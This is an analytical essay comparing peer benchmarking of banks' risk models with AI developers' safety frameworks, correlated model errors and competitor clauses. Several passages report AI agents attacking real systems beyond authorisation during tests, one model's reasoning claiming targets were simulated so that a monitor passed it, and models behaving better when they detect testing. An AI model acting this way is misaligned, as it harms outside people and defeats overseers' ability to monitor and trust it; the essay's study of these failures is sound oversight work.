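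When one model sets every large bank's buffer, a mistake in it affects all of them, whether or not they have read the model. Secrecy prevents banks from exploiting the mistake, but it also prevents academics and rival modellers from finding it. Secrecy also did not make the stress test hard to predict. The Risk.net article cites a 2017 working paper from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, which found an almost perfectly linear relationship between banks' loan losses in the milder and severe scenarios. The article concedes that openness would not necessarily make banks complacent, but objects that outsiders could not tell if it did.

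In February 2026 the Fed settled that year's scenarios and kept existing buffers in place until 2027 while it finished the overhaul, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026). On 30 September the Federal Reserve (2026) announced the final changes. Supporters had again won the vote 6 to 1, according to Campbell's *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (2026). The Fed will seek comment on scenarios and models every year and average each bank's results over two years.

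The averaging begins in 2028, according to 鲍's article *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The Fed expects it to halve the yearly swings in requirements without changing their level much. Barr voted against the package again. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, wants the Fed to stop using the test to set capital requirements and instead use it as a flexible tool for finding weaknesses and challenging banks' assumptions.

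Nobody can yet check the monoculture warning against results under the new rules. The signs to look for are banks cutting their own modelling staff and holding more of whatever the published models treat as safe. Outsiders will be able to observe banks' holdings more easily than the quality of their modelling.

### A standard formula has the same problem

The most obvious alternative to benchmarking is to abandon internal models and apply the regulator's fixed table to every bank, but this is even more uniform, so it doesn't answer the objection that benchmarking makes banks alike. If the table's weight for some type of loan is too low, it is too low by the same amount at every bank, and because the weights are public, every bank can see which loans require too little capital for their risk. The single corporate weight of 1988 had this flaw. Euro-area banks could likewise hold Greek government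 bonds at a weight of zero before Greece's private creditors took heavy losses in 2012.

So uniformity alone can't be a decisive objection to peer benchmarking. But unlike the median, the table can be set too high on purpose, and a regulator can raise a weight for every bank on the same day. A lender that thinks a company's PD is 1.9% can also keep that estimate and price the loan accordingly, because its capital requirement no longer depends on what it reports.

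Under benchmarking, by contrast, the reported estimate prompts the supervisor's questions and determines the capital charge, so that is what a bank will adjust. However, supervisors who rely on the table alone have no reported PDs to compare, so they would not find Bank 1 or Bank 5.

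## Whether AI developers share an optimistic error

Five years of default records showed that German banks had underestimated default risk. AI developers have no comparable record, because the catastrophes that their safety frameworks describe have not happened and most developers publish no probabilities that anyone could check later. The evidence on whether they share an optimistic error is therefore indirect.

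The view that AI developers share an optimistic error combines two claims. The first is that their errors are correlated, so that if one developer misjudges a danger, the others probably do too. The second is that they tend to underestimate risk. Correlated errors need not be optimistic. If a dozen developers all relied on the same alarmist test, their errors would be highly correlated, but they would overestimate the risk.

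### Where correlated errors could come from

METR's survey showed that most developers' frameworks cover the same few dangers, and developers also test for them in similar ways. If a widely used biology test leaves out the practical skill that holds novices back, every developer that relies on it will misjudge its models in the same direction. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write software and check one another's work, treats the fact that models come from different companies as weak evidence that they are independent, because companies train on overlapping public text, build on common base models and use common test suites.

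Developers also depend on a small group of outside testers. METR is investigating four incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems during tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also wants METR to review an incident of its own, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). In the Anthropic cases, a single supplier had built all the tests, and each mistakenly left the model connected to the internet. Any other customer of such a supplier could end up with the same fault.

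AI models do much of the grading because no team of people could read millions of transcripts. To find more incidents in its records, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts for misconduct by Claude. A grader with the same blind spots as the model it grades will overlook the same things.

### How alike the models' mistakes are

Several studies have measured how often language models make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Across 349 models and a second set of 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or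 with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often with each other, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture.

Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even two strangers taking the same exam would share more mistakes than chance predicts. But a majority vote will not remove shared errors, whatever causes them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a legal question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer 98.4% of the time, but the vote could not identify which one.

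Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that allows for the fact that two good models will often agree simply because both are right. It is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their errors were independent, they would agree about 65% of the time. If they actually agree 80% of the time, the measure is 0.15/0.35, or about 0.42. Independent models score 0.

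Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in the same band. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. They also had nine models grade the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. The graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. This correlation averaged 0.84, and was still 0.35 to 0.65 after they controlled for accuracy. One grader gave 71% to a smaller model from its own family and 67% to a more accurate model from another company.

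These two studies used multiple-choice tests and older models. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on mathematics problems with open answers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would fail on about 2.1%. Seventeen is a small number, and a few faulty answer keys would inflate it.

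Chen also proved that pairwise correlations don't determine how often everyone is wrong at once. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and each pair is wrong together a quarter of the time, as if their errors were independent. All three might never be wrong together, or they might be wrong together a quarter of the time. A supervisor who compared developers two at a time could therefore miss a failure common to all of them.

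Forecasting is closer to risk judgment than answering exam questions is. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro gives as usual among human forecasters. The method makes the models look more alike than they are, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

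All three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. On a question about whether an accident will happen, this shared bias would be pessimistic.

These studies are about models, but a company's risk judgments are made by people, who may use models. The findings apply most directly where a model does the grading, and there the direction of the error depends on the test. On a test of good conduct, a grader that shares the model's blind spot will pass misconduct, so the model will look safer than it is. Anthropic found an example when it ran one type of automated monitor on a record of Claude Mythos 5 attacking real systems. The model's reasoning had claimed that the systems were simulated, and the monitor accepted this claim.

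On a test of dangerous ability, a lenient grader makes the model look more dangerous, which errs toward caution. But Kim and colleagues found that a grader is lenient only toward models less accurate than itself. It underrates more accurate models because it marks their correct answers wrong when it would have answered incorrectly itself. A developer testing its most capable model may have only weaker models to grade it, and they would understate the danger. Tests with a reliable answer key avoid both problems.

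### What 241 models answer when asked about extinction

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The question came from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, and Kauk put it to each model five times.

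| | 241 models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

If the models were 241 independent forecasters, the textbook formula would give their average a margin of error of about 0.6 points. Kauk does not treat them as independent. The models probably learned their answers partly from published surveys of experts, and 18% of their explanations mention surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Their agreement is therefore mostly evidence that they learned from the same sources. The standard deviation is also lower among the newer half of the models (3.4 points) than among the older half (5.5 points), but there is no outcome to show whether the newer models are closer to the truth.

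The results don't suggest that the models lean toward optimism. Their median estimate is twice the researchers', although their mean is lower because some researchers gave very high figures. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. These results don't show what the companies believe, but they do mean that a developer who asked several models to check its own estimate of this risk would probably get answers close to 10% from all of them.

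### Why the errors might lean toward too little risk

A developer that places a model below a danger threshold can release it sooner and with cheaper safeguards, so it gains from a low estimate, as a bank does. This pressure may also reach outside testers, because companies control their access to unreleased models. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers therefore "have to stay on their good side". Some testers now get days instead of weeks to examine a model before release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Readers of the results often can't judge how much this matters, because *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most of the published evaluation reports it examined omitted the testers' conflicts of interest and how much access they had.

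Commercial interest doesn't always favour low risk estimates. Saying that a model is dangerously capable also advertises its ability, and a company that markets itself on safety benefits from looking careful.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a test can prove that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one, because the testers may have used poor instructions or left out a tool that a real attacker would have. In one security test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of software flaws of a certain kind. When other researchers gave it better tools, it exploited 71% in one attempt and 100% in several. Testers can miss an ability a model has, but they can't easily draw out one it lacks, so developers that make this error usually underestimate risk.

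Behavioural tests have a similar weakness. They can catch misbehaviour only in situations that someone thought to include, and Chan says that models increasingly detect when they are being tested. If models behave better when they detect a test, every developer's results will make its models look better behaved than they are.

Some testing errors instead overstate what models can do. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a test, companies may be training on it, in which case the scores would overstate what the models can do elsewhere. Exam-style biology questions also leave out laboratory work, so a high score may exaggerate how much a model would help a novice.

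### How selection makes the firms that go ahead too optimistic

Even if developers had no commercial interest and perfect tests of average accuracy, the firms that go ahead would tend to be the ones that had underestimated the risk. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any one member can take a step that affects everyone. All members want what is best for everyone, and each acts on their own judgment of whether the step is wise. The step happens more often than it should, because one overly optimistic member is enough to make it happen. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

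Normal distributions make the size of the effect easy to work out. Suppose firms' estimates are scattered around the true risk in a bell curve, with no shared bias, and a firm goes ahead if its estimate is below some cut-off. Measure the cut-off, c, in standard deviations from the true risk. The average error of the firms that go ahead is then

−φ(c) / Φ(c)

standard deviations, where φ(c) is the height of the standard bell curve at c and Φ(c) is the share of the curve below c. If the cut-off equals the true risk, which is also the average of all the estimates, c is 0. The formula gives −0.399/0.5, or about −0.8. So if only the firms with below-average estimates go ahead, their mean is about 0.8 standard deviations too low.

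| Highest risk that firms accept | Share of firms that go ahead | Average error of those firms | Chance that at least one of 12 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation above the true risk | 84% | −0.3 | Almost 100% |
| Equal to the true risk | 50% | −0.8 | Almost 100% |
| 1 standard deviation below the true risk | 16% | −1.5 | 87% |
| 2 standard deviations below the true risk | 2% | −2.4 | 24% |

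In the bottom two rows, the true risk is higher than any of the firms would knowingly accept, so none should go ahead. Yet with 12 independent firms, the number of AI developers in METR's survey, at least one probably will when the true risk is one standard deviation too high. The error is also largest where going ahead is the worst mistake.

Developers usually publish their risk judgments when they release a model, so peer benchmarking can miss the judgments that led firms to withhold one. Suppose the true chance of some harm is 2%, and firms' estimates are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If only firms with estimates below 2% release, the published estimates will average about 1.2%. They will also agree more closely than the full set, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. A supervisor could avoid this distortion by also asking for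 judgments on withheld models.

The calculation assumes that the firms face the same decision and err independently. Real developers judge different models, and they can release a model with stronger safeguards when they are worried. Correlated errors reduce the effect of having many firms, just as correlated banks count as fewer independent ones. Twelve firms with identical errors would behave like one firm, and if the shared error were optimistic, all twelve would go ahead.

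As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which each member gives weight to the group's judgment. This is close to a case for peer comparison. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support the principle. That is a good reason to hesitate before telling dissenters to conform, but it does not change the statistical argument for the curse. A cautious developer that conformed to a group of released models would also move toward risk estimates that selection for release had made too low.

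### The 2025 critique of evaluation reports

Selection and commercial interest are reasons to expect optimism. One can check whether developers' published conclusions are too reassuring by comparing them with the test results in the same reports. Stein-Perlman (2025) made this comparison for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, and found that the results often looked strong and the companies mostly didn't explain why they meant the models were safe.

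OpenAI concluded that its model o3 was only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Of the four biology tests it reported, OpenAI said the first was close to saturation, and o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. Stein-Perlman could not find what result would have changed OpenAI's conclusion. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet consistently enable progress through the key stages of making a weapon, and supported this with six multiple-choice tests and no human scores for comparison. Anthropic gave thresholds for many of its tests but mostly did not explain what they meant.

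Stein-Perlman also gave examples of tests that had understated what models could do. DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then recalculated it to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72. On another set of research tasks, Anthropic measured 0.21 for a model that had scored 0.51 when METR tested it. Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, so part of that gap may come from differences in method.

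The critique shows that the published evidence was too thin to support the conclusions, which may still have been right. Stein-Perlman calls the examples of weak testing cherry-picked, because there was too little public information for a systematic analysis, and accepts that DeepMind's cybersecurity results were low enough to suggest that its claim was true. This evidence also concerns models from the first half of 2025. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compared later reports with the STREAM reporting standard, still recommends more transparency where reporting is limited.

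### What the 2026 incidents revealed

In 2026, events tested some of the developers' judgments about how their models behave. In April, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far, meaning the one that most reliably acts as its makers intend. Its judgment was hardly complacent, though. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic also said the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released, because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves.

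The incidents that Anthropic disclosed from July onward involved four other models, including the later Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that its earlier reports had described milder forms of the same recklessness in pursuit of a task and the same biased reasoning about whether the systems under attack were real. Its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Those checks had never included a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. When Anthropic built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%.

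Anthropic also initially underestimated both the severity and the number of the incidents. On 30 July it said that they were closer to operational failures, partly because the models had described their targets as simulated, but it later withdrew that interpretation. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents and missed a fourth.

AISI's test in late July is useful because a government body ran it and compared several companies' models on the same tasks. AISI gave seven models difficult security challenges, with open internet access and the developers' safeguards against misuse turned off. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of these were in the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and one was in the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took no such action in their 44 runs. AISI found no evidence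 that the unauthorised actions caused harm.

AISI had made an optimistic error of its own, writing that the behaviour was of "an extent and severity we did not anticipate". It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. It had also not thought that models with alignment training needed an explicit instruction to leave outsiders alone. It described its settings as common practice in the field. An earlier AISI study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, found no confirmed case in which any of four advanced models sabotaged safety research. The study addressed a different question, so its result may well be right, but it gave no warning of the behaviour seen in July.

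OpenAI's cases are better evidence of slow detection than of failed predictions. The company published six in September under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*), which came with a new internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By mid-October the total had reached 19, mostly from May and June. OpenAI rated two of the latest cases as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). If the company didn't know about a critical incident, it based its risk judgments in those months on a record that understated the problems.

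Incidents are a lopsided sample, since nobody discloses that a model behaved better than its maker predicted. They can show that a risk judgment was too low in a particular case, but not that such judgments are too low on average. Their frequency is also reassuring in one respect, because Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious as the four incidents, although Claude did much of the searching. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack.

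Nobody has yet collected developers' judgments from before release and scored them against later events, as the EBA's staff did with PDs. Until someone does, the incidents support a fairly narrow conclusion, that Anthropic and AISI shared an optimistic error about one kind of behaviour. Both underestimated how far a capable agent would go to finish a task, partly because neither had tested for it. The incidents are weak evidence of how well developers judge the risk of biological weapons, where no comparable event has tested their judgments. AISI's results also largely reflect the behaviour of one model, which accounted for nine of the ten runs.

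### Decisions on the side of caution

Developers have sometimes acted on a high estimate of risk to their own disadvantage. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards that its framework reserves for models that could help people make biological weapons, although it could say only that the model might have crossed that threshold. In April 2026 it kept Mythos Preview from general release because it judged the model too dangerous. In September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) reports that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's comparison.

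These decisions show that commercial interest does not always win. They are weaker evidence against the selection argument, which predicts that developers will hold back some models and is about the models they release. OpenAI also made the GPT-6.1 decision after the model failed tests, so it shows that OpenAI acts on problems its tests detect. The summer's incidents came from problems that tests had missed.

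The Opus 4 decision is the best counterexample, because Anthropic added safeguards before it had proof that the model had a dangerous ability. A developer that does this whenever it can't rule out such an ability has corrected for much of the optimism in its tests. Anthropic did not apply the same precaution to Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, which it judged below the threshold for reasons Stein-Perlman found unclear.

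The three companies also reached different conclusions about biological weapons in the first half of 2025. Only Anthropic said that its best model might already be dangerous. The models were not identical, so all three companies could have been right. But a supervisor comparing the reports would have had a reason to ask OpenAI and Google DeepMind what they knew that Anthropic didn't. That reason existed only because one developer was willing to differ publicly from the others.

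## Safety rules that AI developers tie to what competitors do

Some AI developers have clauses in their safety frameworks that allow them to loosen a safeguard if a competitor releases an equally capable model without one. These clauses are based on marginal risk, the risk a model adds relative to a stated baseline.

### How the baseline changes the answer

Developers have a good reason to work with marginal risk. A model's total risk is hard to quantify because catastrophes are so rare and depend so much on circumstances, but a company can fairly easily test whether novices do better at a laboratory task with its model than without it. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out the difficulty of quantifying total risk in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief for the London nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and they consider marginal risk a sensible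 measure in general.

The result depends on what the novices use instead, which might be only a search engine, the best models of some past year, or a competitor's current model. Suppose the yearly chance of a certain catastrophe is 1.0% without AI and 1.2% with the models of 2023. Ten companies then release one model each, and each release adds 0.2 percentage points. Every company accepts an increase of up to 0.5 points over its baseline.

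| Release | Yearly chance of catastrophe | Increase over no AI | Increase over 2023 models | Increase over models already on the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.4% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Second | 1.6% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Third | 1.8% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Tenth | 3.2% | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

Companies that use a world without AI as the baseline would stop at the second release, and companies that use 2023 models would stop at the third. If each company measures against the models already on the market, no company stops, and the chance of catastrophe more than triples. None of the ten has misjudged its own contribution, and a supervisor who compared their estimates would see ten figures of 0.2 and no outlier. Comparing a company's model with a rival's also cancels any error that their test scores share, just as comparing banks' estimates of default probability cancels errors common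 to the banks.

Fixed baselines have drawbacks too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, objects that a baseline fixed in 2023, for example, could hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards. Such a baseline also doesn't account for changes in the threat that are unrelated to AI.

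Other industries also use marginal risk, but usually to demand more safety. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

### What the companies have written

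By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published a safety framework. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, which compares its models with "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". Microsoft is clearer because it counts currently available open-weight models, which anyone can download.

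OpenAI added a competitor clause to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it at the time. Under the clause, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability, the levels at which OpenAI requires special safeguards, without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

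OpenAI still uses its Preparedness Framework. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and EU requirements, the company says it will keep using and developing the older document alongside the new one. OpenAI also cited the Preparedness Framework in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), where it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model. The *Frontier Governance Framework* keeps the 2021 baseline for biological and chemical weapons. So OpenAI uses a fixed baseline to judge how dangerous a model is, but may consider a rival's conduct when it decides how well to protect that model.

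Anthropic's clause has changed most. In 2023 the company reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 it extended this right to any case in which another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it might then lower its own safeguards because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

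Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy started from strong safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if competitors did not match them. The new one starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept its existing protections but dropped its pledge to pause. It also turned some planned measures, such as security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry.

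The revision matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing. Under the old policy, a company that couldn't tell whether its rivals had adequate safeguards had to keep its own strong ones. Under the new policy, the same uncertainty leaves it with the weaker set. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, lists the cases in which the company will match or exceed others:

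| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay as needed to do so |
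| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if it probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. The commitment to match safe competitors applies only if all of them are safe. If there were five competitors and Anthropic had an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each one, it would have strong evidence about all five only about a third of the time. In a close race with one careless competitor, neither commitment to delay applies. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

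Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025, but the revised framework still allows the company to adjust its security level if a model's capabilities are not "meaningfully different from other publicly available models" with weaker security. The framework also describes some safeguards as useful to society only if the whole industry adopts them.

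Meta went furthest in its first framework, which made the comparison part of the definition of danger. A model reached the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Taken literally, this definition means that if two companies released equally dangerous models on the same day, neither model would be critical, because an attacker could use the other.

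The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* largely closes this gap. A model now counts as high risk if it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, and Meta will deploy such a model only after reducing the risk to a moderate level. To decide which catastrophes to cover, Meta asks what people can do with existing tools but without general-purpose AI, so an outcome can still count as new even if a rival's model already makes it possible. The phrase "uniquely enable" remains in one of the two routes to the critical level. Meta also tests a group of comparable models, including outside ones, and promises to publish the results next to its own. This comparison provides information but does not by itself permit weaker safeguards.

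### The case for matching a rival

The companies' argument is strong when attackers can choose freely among models. Suppose ten groups a year try to make a biological weapon, and each has a 1% chance of success with an unprotected model and a 0.1% chance without one. If all ten can already use a rival's unprotected model, they will succeed 0.1 times a year on average, whether or not a second company protects its own equally capable model. The second company would pay for safeguards, delay its products and refuse some legitimate customers without making anyone safer.

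Anthropic also argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do useful safety research and influence policy. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund, who at first disliked the 2026 revision, came to agree that this collective action problem is real. They also think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it would break under pressure.

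The revision may also improve risk judgments. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could oblige Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or even to pause, so it had a reason not to declare it. Banks have the same incentive to underestimate PD, because a higher PD means they must hold more capital. Loosening the link between the estimate and the safeguards weakens this incentive.

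### Three judgments a company has to get right

A company that wants to lower its safeguards without adding to the total risk must first establish that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own. Companies find it hard to judge how dangerous even their own models are, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. For a rival's model, a company may have to rely on published test results that are incomplete, flattering or not comparable with its own. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, which helps.

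When a company's safety rules depend on what competitors do, overrating a rival's model is dangerous because the company concludes that it can protect its own model less. In other settings, overrating a model's abilities is usually a cautious mistake. Weak tests underrate abilities more often than they overrate them, so a company that tests the rival's model itself is less likely to make this mistake than one that believes the rival's advertising.

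Next, the company must judge that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Rivals keep some safeguards secret, and others, such as monitoring or steps taken during training, may not show in the model's answers. Two companies can also get equal protection from different techniques. Williams and colleagues add that developers seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring even their own safeguards, and that a company may be biased toward overrating its own safeguards and underrating its competitors'.

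Finally, the company has to judge that loosening its safeguards would leave the total risk about the same. In the example of the ten groups, all ten knew about the unprotected model and could switch to it. Suppose instead that four would only try the better-known, protected model. The expected number of successes is then 0.064 a year with its safeguards in place and 0.1 without them, which is more than 50% higher. Attackers may also get more from two models with different strengths than from either one alone.

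The argument fails for accidents because the harm grows with the number of users. Suppose a small rival has 10 million users and no safeguard against bad medical advice. It causes one serious injury per million users. A large company has 100 million users, and its safeguard keeps the rate at 0.2 per million. Together they cause 30 injuries. If the large company dropped its safeguard because the small one has none, they would cause 110.

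Loss of control is similar. If two poorly controlled models each have a 1% chance of escaping human control, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%. Williams and colleagues also warn that several escaped models might make one another more dangerous. The companies' argument is therefore strongest for deliberate misuse by people who know the market, and weak for accidents and loss of control.

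### How standards could slip

A single company could lower the standard quickly. Suppose five developers each block 95% of dangerous requests, and one cuts its rate to 60%. The average falls to 88%. If the other four have a clause like OpenAI's and cut their rates to 65%, each is still more protective than the first company, but the average is now 64%. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent some of this, if the companies judge the overall risk correctly.

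Peer benchmarking would do better here at first. After the first company's cut, the median is still 95%, so a supervisor would question the defector. But under the competitor clauses, the defector becomes the reference point for the other four companies, and once they have moved, the median is 65% and the defector hardly stands out.

Standards could also slip gradually, through small increases in risk like those in the ten releases. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the six companies with the clauses, warns about this and calls it "risk creep". It suggests that developers commit to standards at least as strict as the current industry baseline and share enough information about their safeguards for others to compare. This would help prevent a sudden drop, but a baseline that moves with the industry can still decline slowly.

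Companies also have reasons not to loosen their safety rules. Customers and recruits may prefer a company with a good safety record. Williams and colleagues point out that a company that recognises a risk, installs a safeguard and later removes that safeguard would struggle to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable. They compare the company to an asbestos mine whose workers were also exposed at other mines. The mine could argue that the workers would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold it liable.

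EU rules allow at least one comparison of this kind. Under the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) presents it, developers need not meet the security requirements for a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. This makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one. Models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model also get lighter treatment, including exemptions from six-monthly reassessment and outside evaluation. Developers get this lighter treatment for models at least as safe as the reference, whereas a competitor clause lets a developer be less safe than before. Williams and colleagues find it unclear whether the Code lets a company cite a competitor's conduct to relax its other protections, such as refusals of dangerous requests.

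### The difference from herding

A competitor clause lets a developer lower its safeguards and openly say why, without changing its risk estimate. Outsiders lose less information this way than when a bank herds, because the bank changes its estimate without disclosing the reason. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the existing risk. If Anthropic justifies going ahead by citing marginal risk while the industry-wide risk is high, it must also describe how its competitors compare, what role the comparison played, and what it has done to encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the report.

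But a candid estimate does not protect people by itself. A supervisor who compared only developers' risk judgments could find them accurate and in agreement even as the safeguards weakened. To detect this, the supervisor would also have to compare the safeguards, both with one another and with a fixed standard.

### Whether anyone has used such a clause

There appears to be no public case of a company lowering an existing safeguard under one of these clauses. OpenAI has promised to announce any such step. Anthropic says in its July 2026 policy that the situation it fears, in which careless developers overtake a careful one that has paused, "has not yet arisen".

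Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its safety framework comes closest to an example, because the company withdrew promises about future safeguards and gave competitors' likely behaviour as a main reason. Williams and Freund worry that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will cite the revision to weaken their own commitments without adopting its new reporting duties.

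Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026, the kind of report that the new policy requires, gives little sign that the company has used competitors as an excuse. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) welcomes the report's coverage of both absolute and marginal risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from very low to low. It also reports that Anthropic loosened biology safeguards on one public model during the year, but does not connect that decision with competitors.

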